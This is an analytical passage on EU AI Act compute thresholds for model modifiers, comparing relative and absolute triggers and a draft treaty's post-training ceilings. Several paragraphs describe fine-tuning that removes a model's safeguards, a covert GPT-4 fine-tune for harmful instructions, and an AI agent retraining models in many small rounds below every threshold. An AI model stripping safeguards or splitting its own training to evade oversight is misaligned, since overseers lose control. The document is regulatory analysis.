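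| Base model | Trigger if compute is known | Trigger if compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Ordinary, 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Systemic risk, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Systemic risk, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The second row has by far the largest drop in the trigger, a factor of 90. A modifier of that model can spend about $3 million on computation before becoming a provider if it knows the base model's compute, but only about $34,000 if it does not, even though the base and modified models are the same in both cases.

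The drop is so large because each fallback is set for the smallest model in its class, and ordinary models range from about 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. As a result, when the base model's training compute is unknown, someone who modifies a model just above 10^25 FLOP can use 100 times as much compute before reaching the threshold as someone who modifies one just below it. The modifier must also know the base model's class, which may be hard to determine without knowing its training compute.

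The fallback gives modifiers a strong reason to find or estimate the base model's compute, since a credible estimate usually raises the trigger. It also makes a base model more attractive if its developer publishes the figure. The April draft's exemption from the running total did the opposite by rewarding modifiers who didn't know the figure. But a developer that doesn't care whether others build on its model, or would prefer that they didn't, can now make modification more burdensome for them by not publishing the figure.

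How often the fallback applies depends on what counts as being unable to estimate. Suppose a modifier knows the parameter count but knows only that the developer probably used between 15 and 36 trillion tokens. No single estimate is within the 30% margin for both ends of that range. The Commission does not specify whether the modifier should choose a figure in the middle, use the lower end or switch to the fallback. Using the lower end would be sensible, because a modification below a third of the smallest plausible base compute is also below a third of the true figure.

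A fallback could also use the parameter count, which anyone with the weights can find. At the old Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would have taken 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A third of that is 2 × 10^23, six times the current fallback for ordinary models. This estimate is conservative because developers now use more data per parameter.

### Modifications in several steps

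Even with exact figures for each step, it may be unclear how to count a series of modifications. Three successive additions of 30% more than double a model's total compute, although none exceeds one third of the compute used for the version it started from. Orrick observes that the guidelines do not specify whether one modifier's changes over time are added together, so it advises keeping a continuous record. A running-total threshold avoids this problem because the total is the same however many steps a modifier takes. When several companies modify a model in turn, such a threshold works only if each passes its total on to the next, and according to Orrick the Act does not even require modifiers to inform the original provider.

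## How the purpose of the trigger changes the choice

People who disagree about thresholds sometimes want them for different purposes. A trigger can require a modifier to disclose new training data, require someone to assess a dangerous model, or limit how far AI systems can improve themselves without oversight. The April draft had separate figures for the first two purposes, while the July guidelines use one third for both and have no figure for the last.

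### Documentation and copyright

A trigger for a training summary or a copyright policy should reflect how much new material the modifier used. A fixed FLOP threshold allows less new data on larger models, and a threshold set as a share of the original training compute allows more on models that were originally trained on more data. Both also fit reinforcement learning badly. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on at most about 333,000 different questions, and the model wrote the answers itself. The training took at least six times the April figure for ordinary duties, but an outside company that did the same would have little data to describe beyond a set of questions. A company that trained Llama 3.1 405B on 5 trillion tokens of new text would have far more to describe, but would still be below one third of the original compute.

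A rule could instead be based on the number of distinct tokens that came from outside the model. If the threshold were 1 billion tokens, or about 7,700 books, the company with 5 billion tokens of legal text would have to publish a summary whichever base model it chose. Williams and colleagues object that a data threshold misses modifications other than fine-tuning and that modifiers can stop just below it, but these objections matter little for a training summary. A modification without new data leaves nothing to summarise, and the public loses little if a modifier stops at 990 million tokens.

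Counting tokens works less well for documentation, because companies that build on a model need to know how its behaviour has changed, and fine-tuning on a thousand examples can change it a lot. A very light duty with no threshold might work better. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could keep records of the original model and what they did to it, much as EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and whom they sold it to. This would add little work, since modifiers normally have the information already.

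### The documentation gap below the threshold

Under the July guidelines, no one has a clear duty to update a model's documentation after a modification below the one-third threshold. Orrick argues that this could defeat the purpose of the transparency rules, because new data can give a model different biases and risks. Even if the duty stays with the original provider, as Orrick thinks, that provider may not know what changed.

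Orrick suggests that the original provider use contracts to require modifiers to report their changes, supply documentation, allow audits, pay for updates and cover any fines they cause. This is practical for a company that licenses its model to a few dozen known customers, but not for one that publishes its weights.

Open-source providers also risk losing their exemption if they add such terms. The European Commission requires a free and open-source licence to let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission accepts conditions such as crediting the original developer, and proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. A duty to report every fine-tuning run does not obviously fit either category.

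The gap is smaller for open models below the systemic-risk threshold, because their providers are exempt from technical documentation. These providers must still publish a summary of their training data, but only the modifier can summarise the data used in the modification. The sensible solution is to require modifiers to summarise only their own data, with a threshold much lower than one third of the base model's compute.

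### Systemic risk

The systemic-risk duties exist because of what the finished model can do, however much of that ability the modifier added. When the base model used less than 10^25 FLOP, a running total of training compute fits this purpose best because it counts both the original training and the modification.

A threshold on cumulative compute doesn't work on its own once the base model is above 10^25 FLOP, because even someone who trained the model on a thousand more examples would exceed it. The rule also needs a minimum size for the modification. A fixed amount of compute is a better minimum than a share of the base model's compute, because a more capable base model generally needs less extra training to reach a given level of danger, but a share would allow it more.

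A fixed number becomes outdated, but the April figure partly avoided this problem because the AI Office defined it as a third of the Act's systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can change that threshold, and the figure for modifiers would have changed with it.

### Duties on modifiers or on original developers

Regulators can also reduce the risks of modification through the original developer. Williams and colleagues think a modifier should ideally have duties only if the modification has raised, or is likely to have raised, risk to an unacceptable level, and if regulating the modifier as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk.

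Original developers could test what others might do to their models, leave a safety margin for likely modifications, vet customers, and monitor fine-tuning on their own servers. In one of Williams and colleagues' examples, the developer blocks fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original compute, or runs extra checks before allowing it. A relative threshold is easy to apply here because the developer knows how much compute it originally used.

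These controls mostly stop working once the weights are public, and they are imperfect for closed models too. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface so that it acted on harmful instructions. Strict duties could also lead original developers to prohibit all modifications, which would protect them from competition.

Duties on modifiers let a regulator intervene directly, but there are many modifiers. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Many modifiers also know too little about the base model to find or fix the risks they create.

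Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and with duties on original developers, then add duties for selected modifiers if those measures proved insufficient. These modifiers would have to register and show either that their modification had not raised risk to an unacceptable level or that they had taken effective precautions. By March 2025, Williams and colleagues had found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

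Their proposal for safety margins suggests an alternative to both kinds of threshold. The original developer could state how much modification its risk assessment covers, such as 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and anyone who exceeded that amount would have to assess the model again. This would follow the Commission's reasoning more closely than the one-third threshold does, because that reasoning depends on what the original provider could have foreseen. But a developer could declare a very small margin to shift responsibility onto others, so a regulator would have to set a minimum.

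### AI systems that modify AI systems

Any threshold for single modifications is weak against an AI system that makes many small ones. Suppose an AI agent retrains a model every few days, each time using 1% of the total compute behind the current version. After 100 rounds, the total is 2.7 times the starting amount, but no round has come near a relative threshold of one third. If the base model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as DeepSeek's V3 did, the last round uses about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, so no round reaches an absolute threshold of 3 × 10^24 either. Each round could still matter, since R1's large gains took only 1% to 3% of V3's compute. A rule meant to slow this process would have to limit the total compute used over a period, such as a year, across all versions descended from the same model.

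The laboratories most likely to automate their research in this way would be modifying their own models. The July trigger never applies to such modifications, because the Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The April draft applied its two thresholds to developers modifying their own models too. A modification above the lower threshold would have been a distinct model with its own documentation and training summary. Above the higher threshold, the developer would also have had to assess that model's systemic risk separately. Modifications below the lower threshold would only have created new versions of the existing model.

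The July approach is more lenient in that it no longer sets a definite amount of further training that requires a fresh assessment, as the April approach did, but it still places continuous duties on providers. A provider must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. It must also add its own later training to the model's cumulative compute and notify the Commission if the total will pass 10^25 FLOP. A laboratory's changes to its own model therefore count towards a running total, while changes by outsiders are measured against a relative threshold. For an agent making 100 small changes, a continuous duty is better than a trigger that each change is too small to reach.

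Whether the duties apply before release is less clear. They cover models on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. However, the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. According to a recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only to train its successor could argue that it was still doing research, while the Commission could cite the recital. If the successor has its own large pre-training run, it is a new model, so no modification trigger would apply to it anyway.

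Developers might also try to move training to an affiliate. Williams and colleagues describe a company that sets up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent is not allowed to do. In the EU, a laboratory with a model just below 10^25 FLOP might use a subsidiary to try to keep further training out of its running total. The Commission could respond that the subsidiary was acting on the laboratory's behalf. Williams and colleagues suggest a clearer rule, under which whoever has ultimate economic authority over the development is responsible.

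### A fixed ceiling on post-training

Proposals for international treaties often set a limit on training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes disagreement over whether to count training after the main run and lists suggested limits including 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has a separate limit for modifications. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI that could destroy humanity. Their limits apply to each training run:

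- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Runs above 10^22 FLOP but within these ceilings need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must have access to the code and the data.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

The lower ceiling for post-training is mainly a response to open weights. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with public weights. They think governments could not stop people from using these models but could stop large modifications. The other two designs would be either much stricter or much looser. A limit of 10^24 FLOP on a model's running total would prohibit even the smallest change to these models, while a limit of one-third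 of the original training compute would allow 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for modifying Llama 3.1 405B, 13 times the treaty's limit for new models.

Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so an adversary who spent $1 million on chips could increase its training compute by about a fifth. That increase would not meet the relative criterion of one-third, but it is ten times the treaty's absolute ceiling.

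Ordinary users of open-weight models would keep considerable freedom. The ceiling allows about 41 billion tokens of further training on Llama 3.1 405B, or 240 billion on a 70-billion-parameter model. The s1 experiment and the bank that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would not need approval. An outside company repeating R1's training on V3 would need approval and might be close to the ceiling. The treaty would prohibit a modification as large as the one behind Composer 2.

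Academic researchers would probably find the rest of the treaty more restrictive than the ceiling. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list. The treaty would also restrict research into significantly better ways of training general-purpose models, however little compute it used. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues consider these restrictions necessary because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, so a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would otherwise allow more capable models every year.

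The ceiling does not solve the problem of many small runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. A year of consecutive runs just below that level could add about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to one model, five times the post-training ceiling, without needing approval. The authorities might treat the series as a single run, but the draft has no rule for adding runs together.

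### Combining a fixed number with a share

Regulators could also combine the two kinds of threshold. Let T be the amount of compute above which a modifier becomes a provider, so that the rule applies when M > T. With one third as the share, the simplest combinations are:

- the lower of a fixed figure and a share: T = min(A, B ÷ 3)
- a share with a floor for small actors: T = max(F, B ÷ 3)
- a share with a cap for large base models: T = min(K, B ÷ 3)

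Using the lower of a fixed number and a share of the base model's compute is the same as capping the share at that number, so the effect depends on where the regulator sets the fixed number. At 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the share would almost never matter, because a third of a general-purpose model's compute is rarely less than that. At 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the fixed number would matter only for base models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

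The table applies these designs to three modifications, with A and F set at 10^23 FLOP and K at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The small-base modification trains the annex's 2.5-billion-parameter model, which originally took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, on 5 trillion more tokens. The large open-weight modification trains Llama 3.1 405B for a further 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The low-compute fine-tune trains the same Llama model on 10 million tokens to remove its safeguards.

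| Design | Small base, M = 7.5 × 10^22 | Large open-weight base, M = 1.2 × 10^25 | Cheap fine-tune, M = 2.4 × 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third alone | Yes (T = 6 × 10^22) | No (T = 1.3 × 10^25) | No |
| Lower of 10^23 and one third | Yes (T = 6 × 10^22) | Yes (T = 10^23) | No |
| One third with a floor of 10^23 | No (T = 10^23) | No (T = 1.3 × 10^25) | No |
| One third with a cap of 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes (T = 6 × 10^22) | Yes (T = 3.3 × 10^24) | No |
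| One third with both floor and cap | No (T = 10^23) | Yes (T = 3.3 × 10^24) | No |

The floor exempts anyone who spends less than about $100,000 on chips. That helps start-ups and universities, but it also exempts a rich company that modifies a small model. A regulator could exempt small companies by revenue or staff instead, though Williams and colleagues point out that a developer's size is a poor proxy for risk. The floor does little harm when the trigger is meant to address systemic risk, because small base models are rarely dangerous, but it is a bad idea for training summaries because it leaves 5 trillion tokens undocumented.

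The two fixed numbers that limit the share also suit different purposes. 10^23 FLOP is enough to train Llama 3.1 405B on 41 billion tokens, and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is enough for 1.4 trillion. The lower number is closer to what a training summary needs, while the higher one is more reasonable for a full assessment of systemic risk.

A cap also makes it less of a problem if the base model's training compute, B, is secret. With a cap of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier that uses more than that is a provider whatever B is, and one that uses less than 3.3 × 10^22 almost certainly isn't. Only modifiers between those figures need to know B. Lowering the cap to 10^23 shrinks this uncertain range from a factor of 100 to a factor of three.

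None of these formulas closes the gap that the running total used to fill. The modifier who adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model that took 9 × 10^24 stays below T under either design with a cap. For the systemic-risk duties, a regulator could add a second condition that applies when the base model is at or below the line:

B + M > 10^25 and M > 10^23

The minimum of 10^23 exempts someone who adds a trivial amount of compute to a base model just below the 10^25 line. The modifier again has to know B, but only if the modified model's total might be near 10^25. A series of modifications can still avoid both the cap and the minimum unless the rule adds them together.

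The low-compute fine-tune falls below the threshold in every design in the table, as it would with any workable compute threshold. Williams and colleagues' separate test for safeguards, which does not depend on compute, would cover someone who knowingly removed them. But they also cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. A modifier who did this would not have altered the safeguards knowingly and might have no reason to suspect a problem. A short test of which harmful requests the model refuses, run before and after fine-tuning, could reveal the weakening, but only if modifiers far below any compute threshold had to run one.
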